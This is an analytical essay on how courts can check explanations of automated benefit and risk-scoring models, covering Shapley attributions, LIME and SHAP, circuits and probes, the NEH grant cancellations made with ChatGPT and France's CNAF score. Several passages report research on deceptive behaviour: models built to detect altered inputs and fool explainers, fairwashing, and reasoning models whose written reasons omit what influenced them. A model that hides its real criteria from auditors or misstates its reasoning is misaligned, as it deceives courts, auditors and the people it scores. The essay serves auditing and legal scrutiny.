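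Both explanations are correct. But the statute does not mention moving house, so the agency would rather explain the suspension and the claimant's expert would rather explain the score. Each side prepares its explanation after the dispute begins and may show the court only the version that helps its case. The judge therefore needs to check the explanation's fidelity (how closely it matches what the model computes) and whether its conclusion depends on a choice the party made. The EU court requires companies to describe the procedure they "actually applied", and a judge cannot enforce that without a way to check the description.

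### A postcode the model never uses

Suppose a model adds 40 points for a low income and ignores everything else in the agency's files, including the postcode. Half of all recipients have low incomes. Every low-income recipient lives in the postcode East, and nobody else does. A claimant from East scores 40, which is 20 points above the average, and an expert has to divide those 20 points between income and postcode.

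The Shapley calculation needs a score for cases where only some of the inputs are known, and there are two standard ways to fill in the rest. The *interventional* form takes the missing values from recipients at random, even if this produces a combination that no real recipient has, such as living in East with a high income. The *conditional* form takes them only from recipients who share the known values.

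| Inputs taken from the claimant's file | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Postcode only | 20 | 40 |
| Income only | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| **Postcode's share of the 20 points** | **0** | **10** |
| **Income's share of the 20 points** | **20** | **10** |

The forms differ in the row where only the postcode is known. Everyone in East has a low income, so the conditional form predicts a score of 40 from the postcode alone. Postcode then adds 20 points when it comes first and none when it comes second, so it adds 10 on average.

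Now suppose that most people in East belong to an ethnic minority, and the claimant alleges indirect discrimination, meaning that a neutral rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage without enough justification. The agency can use the interventional form to argue that where she lives played no part, while her expert can use the conditional form to argue that it accounts for half of her extra points. Under either form, the model gives everyone in East 40 points, and would still do so if the agency deleted the postcode from its files. The court needs to know how often the model flags each ethnic group, how often it is wrong, and whether the agency can justify using income, none of which can be learned from either figure.

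The two figures are useful for other questions. The interventional figure of zero correctly shows that the model does not use the postcode, so the agency does not need to supply it. The conditional figure of one half shows a risk in one possible remedy. If the court banned the use of income, a retrained model could produce exactly the same scores from the postcode.

The interventional and conditional forms of the Shapley value are certain to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. An expert who reports "the Shapley value" of an input without naming the form has left the number undefined. For data in tables, the survey recommends using the interventional form by default and discussing the conditional form where inputs are meaningfully related. In a discrimination case,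 the court should ask for both forms.

### When methods disagree

Experts can also choose among attribution methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six of them to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant to predict whether COMPAS would rate that person high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the seven inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where the two methods in most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words.

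The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across such disagreements at work. In a separate survey on how people resolve them, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or not knowing. An expert witness who says she used the standard method may therefore have chosen it out of habit.

In more recent work, Sarpong and Commey argue that many disagreements arise because the methods measure different things and so shouldn't be expected to agree. They suggest checking that both experts explained the same output, defined the inputs in the same way, used the same reference and treatment of missing inputs, and ran enough samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict between the methods. Courts will probably see such conflicts less often than they see experts who answered different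 questions without saying so.

### Hiding a biased input

An organisation can also build a model so that explanations make it look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of one person's file, and SHAP is a widely used program for estimating Shapley shares. Both rely on altered files that often don't resemble any real person's.

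The researchers started with a rule that labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, then trained a detector to distinguish real files from altered ones. Their combined model applied the racist rule to files the detector classified as real and used an irrelevant, made-up input for the rest. LIME ranked the irrelevant input first for every defendant in the test set, although the model's decisions on real files matched the racist rule every time. SHAP was harder to fool, as race lost first place for only 84% of defendants, and the version of the model built to fool it followed the racist rule on 91% of real files.

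Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original COMPAS results almost exactly in *SHLIME*. They also proposed multiplying the LIME and SHAP values together, which kept race visible even when the detector was good enough to hide it from SHAP alone. But they tested this only against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP separately, so it is unknown how well it would work against one designed for the combination.

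*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a model's recorded outputs on real cases to learn how much each input helps to predict the result. It never sends altered files to the model. In each of ten versions of the hidden-bias test, the method ranked the sensitive input first in more than 89% of explanations, while LIME and SHAP did so in more than 5% of explanations only once.

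This is an advance, but the method measures what predicts a score, which may differ from what the model uses. In the postcode example, it would give postcode and income equal importance, because each predicts the score perfectly. It also depends on the records, so an agency that selected which past cases to hand over could still mislead the expert.

A court can guard against the trick in these experiments more simply by checking how often the model flags defendants of each race. That check would have exposed the racist rule immediately, since the model flagged nearly all African American defendants and almost nobody else. An agency that offers attributions as proof of fairness should therefore also have to supply error rates by group.

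### Simple models that stand in for complex ones

Sometimes a party trains a simple model to imitate a complex one, and then explains the simple model. The usual evidence that the simple model is faithful is how often the two models agree, but that figure can be very misleading when few cases are flagged.

The agency's model in the earlier example flags 2,000 of the 20,000 people in group 1 (10%) and 3,000 of the 80,000 in group 2 (3.75%). A stand-in that flags nobody would agree with it on 95% of recipients. Another stand-in could reproduce all 3,000 flags in group 2 but only 750 of those in group 1. It would then flag 3.75% of each group, hiding the disparity, and still agree with the agency's model on 98.75% of recipients. The expert would discover this only by checking the people in group 1 whom the agency's model flags, where the two models agree on 37.5%. A court should ask for agreement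 figures among the people the agency's model flags, separately for each group.

Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a party could use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, which they called fairwashing. This works because many simple models can imitate a complex one about equally well, and the party can present whichever one looks fairest as the explanation.

Outside auditors face the same problem even when no one intends to deceive. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by The Markup, an American news organisation. The Markup could not run Amazon's system, so it trained a stand-in model on listings collected from the site. Using SHAP, Rawal and colleagues found that the stand-in's two most important inputs were whether Amazon owned the brand and the product's reviews. A second model of the same type, trained with different settings,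 was equally accurate, at 69%, but its inputs had a different order of importance. Amazon could have answered the audit by producing this second model. Both models got nearly a third of their predictions wrong, so neither was a strong basis for claims about how Amazon's system works.

### What attributions cannot establish

Even an attribution produced honestly and with sensible settings may not support the conclusion a lawyer wants to draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the shares assigned to the inputs must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the reference group. Second, if the model only adds up separate contributions from each input, each input must get the share it would have had alone.

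Suppose a model's only input is the earnings gap, and it gives the claimant a score of 70 while the average recipient scores 40. The method has to attribute all 30 points of the difference to the earnings gap. The score might rise with the gap around her figure of €215, or it might have peaked at €200 and now be falling. The attribution is 30 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether a slightly smaller gap would help.

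The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. An expert who wants to distinguish models that behave one way near the claimant's file from models that behave another way, using only the attribution, cannot guarantee a better result than guessing. In symbols,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of recognising any "rising" model, and specificity is its lowest chance of recognising any "falling" model. A rule that recognises every "rising" model at least 80% of the time must get some "falling" model right at most 20% of the time. The expert could do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" at random 80% of the time.

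The result applies to sufficiently flexible model types, such as neural networks, but not to linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not prove that SHAP is wrong about a particular benefits model. But the researchers also trained neural networks on eight ordinary datasets and tested whether SHAP could be used to predict if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to that input at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods based only on small changes did much better on data in tables, but not reliably.

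They propose to solve this by changing the inputs and running the model. This always works with enough runs, but it can take many. For ten inputs to a model whose output changes gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. Stewart's proposed limit of 50 queries per decision is far lower.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility* and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. When inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can reflect each model accurately, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and place every input above or below every other. For example, if income and the ratio of debt to income matter about equally, retraining with different random choices can swap their order half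 the time, changing the main reason a lender gives for refusing a loan. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

They conclude that an audit for proxy discrimination based on one model's attributions is a coin flip if the proxy and a related input matter about equally. This is a sound warning against general claims about a system that the agency keeps retraining, but it is less relevant to a single decision, because one particular model scored the claimant and the random choices made during its training are now fixed. An average over 25 models that never scored her would not describe the procedure the agency applied. It is also unclear how much two inputs must differ in effect before their order is stable. With the same correlation of 0.9 and the same modest difference in effect, the order changes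 48% of the time in one set of the paper's simulations and never changes in another.

### What a legal expert made of the explanations

An explanation can also be true to the model but useless as a legal reason. In January 2026, Namazov, Koref and Habernal tested this in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a language model to predict from a case's text whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the text fragments that the prediction seemed to depend on.

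One legal expert selected the passages that supported a violation in ten cases on the right to a fair trial or to private life. A second expert read only the passages selected by the first expert and by the two techniques, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether each set supported the outcome and was sufficient to reach it. ISR's selections failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates without an event. The first expert had chosen fewer, longer passages that kept the events in order.

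Yet MaRC had done well on two automatic tests of fidelity, which measure how much the model's confidence depends on the selected text. It scored 0.78 and 0.61, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for random fragments. The model may really rely on scraps of text, in which case MaRC has revealed a serious defect. Or the tests may be poor, and there is some evidence for this, because ISR ranked above MaRC on a third test that involved retraining the model. The study cannot settle which explanation is right, because it used only ten cases and one expert assessor.

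The result still gives a court reason to ask separately whether an explanation is true to the model and whether the reasons it gives are good ones. The first question needs a technical expert with access to the model, while a lawyer can judge the second. A judge who trusts an explanation because it sounds like legal reasoning may be favoring the party whose explanation is better written.

### A procedure for checking

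An expert can test most explanations in four steps, and the benefits case shows what each involves.

**The expert records the method and settings before calculating anything.** The record includes the model version, the output to be explained, the reference file, the treatment of missing inputs, the number of samples and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist that covers most of this. The agency would also have to say then whether it was explaining the score or the suspension, and why. Lodging the record with the court makes it harder to try ten versions and present only one.

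The expert repeats the analysis with other defensible settings, trying both forms of the Shapley calculation, several reference files and a few random seeds, then reports the full range of results. If the agency used the claimant under 25 as its reference, which hides the effect of the recipient's moves, it has to explain why that choice suits the legal question. That would be difficult here, because the judge wants to know whether moving house raised her score at all.

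**The expert can test an explanation by changing the model's inputs.** They first use the explanation to forecast the result, write the forecast down and then run the model. The 15 points attributed to the recipient's two moves don't predict the effect of deleting both, which lowers her score by 20. The forecast should name the change and the result, for instance that without the moves she would score 50 and still lose her payments. To test a claim that the model ignores postcodes, the expert could change only the postcode in 1,000 real files. If no score changes, the share of all recipients whose scores would change is probably below 0.3%.

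A model built to recognise altered files could pass that test, so the expert should also compare real people who match on everything except the disputed input, and search the code for any routine that treats unusual files differently. Matching can't replace the test, because nobody in East has a high income and there would be no high-income pairs to compare.

The other side's expert should reproduce the result using the same file and settings before trying any others. If the expert can't reproduce it, that can be powerful evidence, as it was for the Houston teachers.

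| Check | Access the expert needs |
|---|---|
| Settings stated in advance | The agency's written statement and the fingerprint of the model file |
| Other defensible settings | Thousands of runs of the model, and real files to use as references |
| Changed inputs | Thousands of runs, and the code that prepares the inputs |
| Comparison of matching people | Past files and scores, but no runs |
| Search for hidden routines | The full code and the model file |
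| Reproduction | Everything the first expert used, including the random seed |

Most benefits models take little computing power to run. By default, SHAP runs a model about 500 times for each explanation and LIME about 5,000 times, which a small model can complete quickly. The agency can protect recipients' privacy by running the expert's tests on its own computers, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined Smart Check. Getting permission to run the model is the bigger obstacle. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to test data and outputs but does not always let them run a system on new inputs. An expert with only that material can compare matching people but cannot change one input and see how the output changes. A court that orders disclosure should therefore explicitly allow the expert to run the model.

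### Whether human reasons are any better

A public body may reply that courts accept reasons from officials without any of this testing, even though a caseworker's stated reason may not be the real reason for her decision. People also naturally give partial explanations that focus on a few key factors, as Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) note in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*.

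The reply is a good answer to a claimant who demands an account of every input. If an official may give three main reasons, an agency may report the three inputs that mattered most, provided it has identified them correctly. The reply is also relevant when the court compares the model with caseworkers. Amsterdam's caseworkers also had biases, so a claimant who proposes replacing a model with human judgement should expect the court to ask how reliable that judgement is.

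The unreliability of human reasons does much less to excuse an untested explanation of a model. When an official gives a reason, she commits herself to a ground for the decision, and the court can ask whether that ground is lawful and fits the facts. An attribution is an expert's later description of the model's calculation, so its value depends on its accuracy. The agency can test that accuracy by rerunning the model on the same file with one fact changed, and it can do this a thousand times in an afternoon. A caseworker can't be tested this way because she can't forget the file before deciding it again.

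## Evidence from inside the model and from its own stated reasons

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its points table with a large language model. The model reads each recipient's whole file, including letters and caseworkers' notes, then produces a risk score and a paragraph of reasons. It has billions of numerical settings, so nobody can read the rule it applies. It is also harder to test by changing one input at a time, because much of the file is free text. An expert can test the effect of a second adult by deleting that person from the population register, but has no entry to delete if the model infers from a recipient's phrasing that she was born abroad.

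The expert could look for that inference inside the model, and the agency could point to the paragraph of reasons. Both kinds of evidence concern the factors behind a score, so they can help a court decide whether the model used something the statute does not allow or treated a protected group differently. They add little to the court's assessment of suitability or necessity.

### Reading and changing a model's internal states

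As a neural network processes a file, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that an expert trains on those numbers to predict a fact about the person. If h is the list of activations for one file, a basic probe predicts "born abroad" whenever

w · h + b > 0.

The weights w and the constant b come from training on files for which the expert knows the answer. Suppose half the test files belong to people born abroad, so guessing would classify about 50% of the files correctly, and the probe classifies 90% correctly. The judge then knows that the activations carry this information, but not that it affects the score, because a model can encode information without using it, just as a caseworker can notice an accent and ignore it.

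To find out whether the score depends on the information, the expert needs an *intervention*, which changes the activations while the model is running. One common method removes the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] w.

The probe can no longer separate the two groups, and the model finishes its calculation from h′. If the share of foreign-born recipients it flags falls from 10% to 6%, the model was probably using what the expert removed. The expert should also remove random directions for comparison, because any damage to a network may change some scores. Even then, the removed direction may have carried information about income as well as birthplace. If the scores stay the same, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

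Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used this approach on protected traits in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had language models screen job applicants and found that realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, led to differences of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. When they neutralised the directions associated with race and gender, the differences fell below 2.5% in every test. A judge would want this kind of evidence about a benefits model because it connects the model's representation of a protected trait to its decisions.

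A probe can detect only what the expert decides to look for. Other methods could reveal a factor that nobody suspected. They divide a model's activations into *features*, which Anthropic (2025) describes as interpretable building blocks of the model's computations, and then trace the *circuits* through which features interact.

| Evidence | What it could tell a judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
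| Probe | Whether the activations carry a protected trait | Whether the trait affects the score |
| Feature | Which concepts the model represents when it reads this file | Whether the expert has labelled the concept correctly |
| Circuit | Which parts of the model produce a particular behaviour | Whether another analyst would find the same parts |
| Intervention | Whether changing a representation changes the score | Whether the change also affected something else |

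These methods can work on large commercial models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence its outputs. But Anthropic has full access to its own model, while an agency that rents a chatbot usually cannot inspect or change its activations. An expert with access should repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, because some methods find apparently meaningful features even when a network's settings are random.

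### Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

Tracing a circuit requires many choices, and two competent analysts may make different ones, as they may with feature attributions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these differences matter for a statement that a company might put in its Annex IV documentation.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on one well-known task. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. A circuit for this task is a subset of the 32,491 connections between the model's components. Software finds a circuit by estimating how much each connection matters to the model's performance. The analyst chooses the search method, how to disable a connection, how to measure performance and how much of it the circuit must preserve, among other settings.

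Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven search methods crashed on the task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers mainly produce the behaviour.

The main result is the share of pairs of settings that led to different statements. If n_c combinations produce statement c and N produce any statement, this share is

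F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same performance measure | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of equal size, with size left out of the statement | 38.2% |

The most common statement, 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Some pairs differ only on circuit size, so 73.2% overstates how often analysts would contradict each other. But based on the published shares, one statement names the early layers and the other names the late layers in about 42% of pairs.

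Different circuits might still be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by running the circuits on the same sentences. The circuits got similar shares of the sentences right, but their agreement on which ones was barely better than chance.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of defensible settings that produce the commonest statement, and α the share of dissent that the regulator will tolerate. The evidence passes if

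π* ≥ 1 − α.

At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement must have a share of at least 80%. Mahale's had 41.1%, and even the vaguest statement intended for an affected person reached 72.9%. Anyone filing such evidence would have to list the defensible settings with a citation for each, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report how many settings produced no result.

A court could use the same rule without deciding which settings are best. Suppose an expert tests the benefits model under 200 defensible settings, and 170 of them (85%) show that birthplace affects the score. That finding passes if the rule lets up to 20% of settings disagree with it, but fails if the limit is 10%. About 26% of pairs of settings would still disagree with each other, so the judge should ask for both the 85% and the 26% figures.

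Agreement between settings does not make a statement true, because they could all share a flaw. A party could also list only settings that favour it, so the other side's expert should be able to add more. Agreement is easiest to reach on vague statements. In Mahale's study, the 2,692 largest circuits all produced the same statement, but a circuit with thousands of connections reveals little about how the model works.

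The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a test on a second model. More than half of the surviving circuits came from a single performance measure. The 73.2% also gives every combination of settings equal weight, but experts with similar training would probably choose more similar settings than this assumes. Experts hired by opposing parties might choose less similar ones.

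The circuits were also more stable than random ones of equal size, so they contain information about the model. A judge has little use for a statement about early or late layers, and Mahale did not test whether analysts would agree on a more useful question, such as whether removing a protected trait changes the output. The study gives courts good reason to make experts report results under many settings, but only weak grounds for excluding all evidence from inside a model.

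### Whether individual neurons are easier to read

Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so in much recent research, researchers trained a second network to find features in the first. This adds another set of choices on which analysts can differ. They can skip this step if the neurons can be interpreted directly.

Results from 2026 suggest that many individual neurons can be interpreted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step of finding the state, and changing them changed the answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that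 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reached similar conclusions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Their colleague Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

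An explanation made of readable parts may still be too long for a court. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs for each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the Goodfire findings apply to commercial models with secret designs.

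An agency that claims to have trained its model to forget nationality should have to show that the information is gone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They also found that examining neurons helps auditors detect hidden behaviours in retrained models.

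The published summaries of these studies describe no test in which independent analysts examined the same model and compared their conclusions. Mahale's figures are not a substitute for such a test, because those circuits consisted of connections between much larger components. A useful test would give several teams the same benefits model and ask each whether birthplace affects the score.

### Why a model's written reasons may be wrong

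A judge can read the benefits model's paragraph of reasons far more easily than a circuit inside the model. But a language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so its written reasons can influence the score only if it writes them first. Even then, something in the file can affect the score without appearing in the reasons.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the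 hint was longer on average, so detail does not make an explanation more trustworthy. Both models are almost two years old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Karvonen and Marks found the same problem with protected traits. The models they tested could infer applicants' race or gender from clues such as their college. The written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias, so a court that relied on it alone would have missed the bias.

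Evidence from inside a model can sometimes show that the model's account of its own reasoning is false. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence. The statement must be about the model that produces it, and the state it reports must be one of the causes of the statement. Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of small language models. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues developers used later. Without the formatting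 that marks a conversation with an assistant, the trained models mostly went back to their earlier behaviour. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

These experiments did not concern official decisions, but the two conditions are useful there too. Suppose the agency asks its model whether birthplace affected a recipient's score, and the model answers no. If its developers trained it to say that it treats everyone equally, it would answer no whether or not that was true. And if the agency asks in June about a score from March, the model has no memory of the March calculation and can only write a new explanation.

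An expert can test the model's stated reasons without examining its internals. Suppose she changes only the stated birthplace in 1,000 files, and 60 recipients move across the threshold. If the stated reasons mention birthplace in only three of those cases, they omit it in the other 57, or 95%. She should also run the original files twice, because many language models give varying answers to the same text. If 20 recipients cross the threshold between those two runs, birthplace probably accounts for only about 40 of the 60.

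### The chatbot and the humanities grants

A court has already ruled on decisions that officials made with a chatbot. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled for them in May 2026.

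Judge McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that the officials who chose which grants to cancel had no legal power to do so. The court permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, and the NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to a free speech law reference site run by MTSU, a Tennessee university.

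The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. NEH staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that the staff had not linked to DEI and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither official read the grant applications. ChatGPT's output was yes for a whaling museum and for an edition of ancient Roman laws.

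None of this was in the 27 documents that the government first gave the court as its record of the decision. Judge McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents, including the first evidence of keyword searches and ChatGPT. On the original record, McMahon had thought the claim that DOGE lacked legal power was unlikely to succeed. It succeeded on the fuller record, which included emails in which the NEH's acting chairman told Fox "it's your decision". The free speech claim had looked strong even before anyone disclosed the use of ChatGPT.

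The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an intermediary step, but the government could not name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasons.

Judge McMahon treated ChatGPT's explanations less consistently. In ruling on equal protection, she inferred from hundreds of them that ChatGPT had classified grants solely because they concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Elsewhere in the opinion, she suggests that ChatGPT may have invented reasons to satisfy Fox. If it did, its explanations are poor evidence of why it answered yes. Fox also told ChatGPT to answer before explaining, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer unless ChatGPT first worked through the question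 in hidden text.

Fox adopted ChatGPT's explanations as his own reasons, so the ruling does not depend on what happened inside the model. When asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he testified, "It's focused on a singular race." That testimony and his own list of search terms, which included "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay", were direct evidence of the government's criteria.

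Part of the reasoning resembles the suitability step of a proportionality review, although the case was not one. The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste. McMahon found that race, religion and sex measure neither, and that nobody had compared the merit of the grants before cancelling them. Reading the question Fox asked was enough to see that it did not measure merit.

The prompt, the spreadsheets, the emails and the officials' testimony therefore mattered more than any account of how ChatGPT worked. They also showed that the officials' lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, although the process had identified only 1,057 as related to DEI. The court found that DOGE had also targeted grants because they dated from the Biden administration, which no explanation of ChatGPT's answers could have shown.

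Prompts and logs would settle less if an agency asked a chatbot a neutral question, such as whether a recipient is likely to have been overpaid. The prompt mentions no protected trait, but the answers could still depend on one. The claimant would need error rates by group and an expert who could rerun the files with details changed. The agency can make these tests possible by keeping the full prompts and answers and recording the model version and its settings. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the logs may be the only evidence left of how it scored people.

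## The French family-benefit risk score taken through the whole review

A French benefits agency scores households with a model that anyone can now read and recalculate, so it is a good test of how far full disclosure helps a court. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) heads a network of local funds that pay family, housing, disability and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. It ranks those households by their risk of overpayment, and inspectors use the ranking to choose whom to check. Every month it calculates more than 13 million scores from data on more than 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a press release from ENAR, a European anti-racism network.

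Fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked CNAF's director to repeal the decision to use the scoring. The director did not reply, and under French law this silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. In October 2024, the organisations challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in case 498440. ANAS, a social workers' association among the claimants, published the application. In January 2026, while the case was pending, CNAF brought in a new model and published its code and coefficients. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published ruling and no referral to the EU court.

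### How CNAF built the model

The main source on the new model is a technical note, Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). CNAF checks 6,000 files a year at random to estimate how often it pays the wrong amount. It built the model from two years of these checks, a total of 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023. France's public auditor, the Cour des comptes, examines whether the sample is representative and whether staff follow the checking procedure.

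The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 in total over at least six months. In the sample, 18% of files met this definition. CNAF looks only for overpayments because it estimates that 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

CNAF used logistic regression, which gives each fact about a household a fixed weight and adds the weights. It will leave the weights unchanged for several years. Before selecting inputs on statistical grounds, it removed sex and address because no benefit rule could explain a link between them and overpayment. It removed nationality as especially sensitive, although some benefit rules depend on it. It also removed records of earlier checks and disputes, and data on behaviour, such as how often someone logs in to the website. It kept facts such as children's ages where a benefit rule could explain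 the link. A benefit rule could also explain the link for receipt of disability benefits, but CNAF dropped that input during the statistical selection.

The score uses two models because CNAF now fills in people's quarterly income declarations for them, using data from employers and benefit bodies. It started in five areas in October 2024 and elsewhere in March 2025. Model 1, which has 17 inputs, scores the months before the change, and model 2, which has 11, scores the months after it. A household's score combines the two according to how many of the last 24 months each covers, so model 1 will no longer be used from March 2027.

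### One household's score

Logistic regression works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Each entry in a file multiplies the household's odds by a factor called an odds ratio:

p/(1 − p) = o₀ × OR₁ × OR₂ × … × ORₖ.

Here p is the household's risk, o₀ is the odds for a reference household whose entries all have a factor of 1, and each OR is the factor for one entry. The note lists the factors but not o₀, so calculating a real score requires taking o₀ from the published program files. This example assumes that the reference household has a risk of 5%.

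A working mother lives alone with two young children. She receives an average of €260 a month in *prime d'activité*, an in-work benefit, and her benefits total €700 a month. This example assumes that her other entries all have a factor of 1.

| Entry | Factor in model 1 | Odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference household | | 0.053 | 5% |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 0.142 | 12% |
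| Total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 0.213 | 18% |
| Child-maintenance question applies to her | 1.9 | 0.405 | 29% |

In the last entry, the factor is 1.9 whether a household declares that it receives maintenance or that it does not, and 1 only if the question does not apply. People answer the question in the quarterly declaration they file for the in-work benefit and for RSA, France's minimum income, so the factor seems to mark everyone who files that declaration. If so, CNAF is wrong to summarise it as a higher risk where there is maintenance, and the claimants are wrong to list it as discrimination based on family situation.

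This also affects what CNAF could tell the mother. Deleting the entry would lower her risk to 18%, but presumably no household receives the in-work benefit without filing a declaration. It would be more useful to tell her that her answer about maintenance made no difference.

A group can have a factor below 1 and still have a higher risk than other households. In the sample, 30% of households with a recorded support plan for RSA recipients were in the target group, compared with 17% of the rest. Yet the plan's factor is 0.9, because it reflects a comparison with households that are alike in the model's other inputs, including RSA.

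Model 2 omits the maintenance entry, and the other two factors are 2.6 and 1.8. With the same 5% starting risk, which may be wrong for this model, the mother's risk is 20%. In March 2026, when most households had 12 months under each model, her combined score would have been about 24%. It would then fall to 20% over the following year even if nothing in her life changed. If she had twice corrected her pre-filled income downwards by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit had not examined the corrections, a further factor of 2.9 would raise her risk under model 2 to 42%.

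### What publication settled

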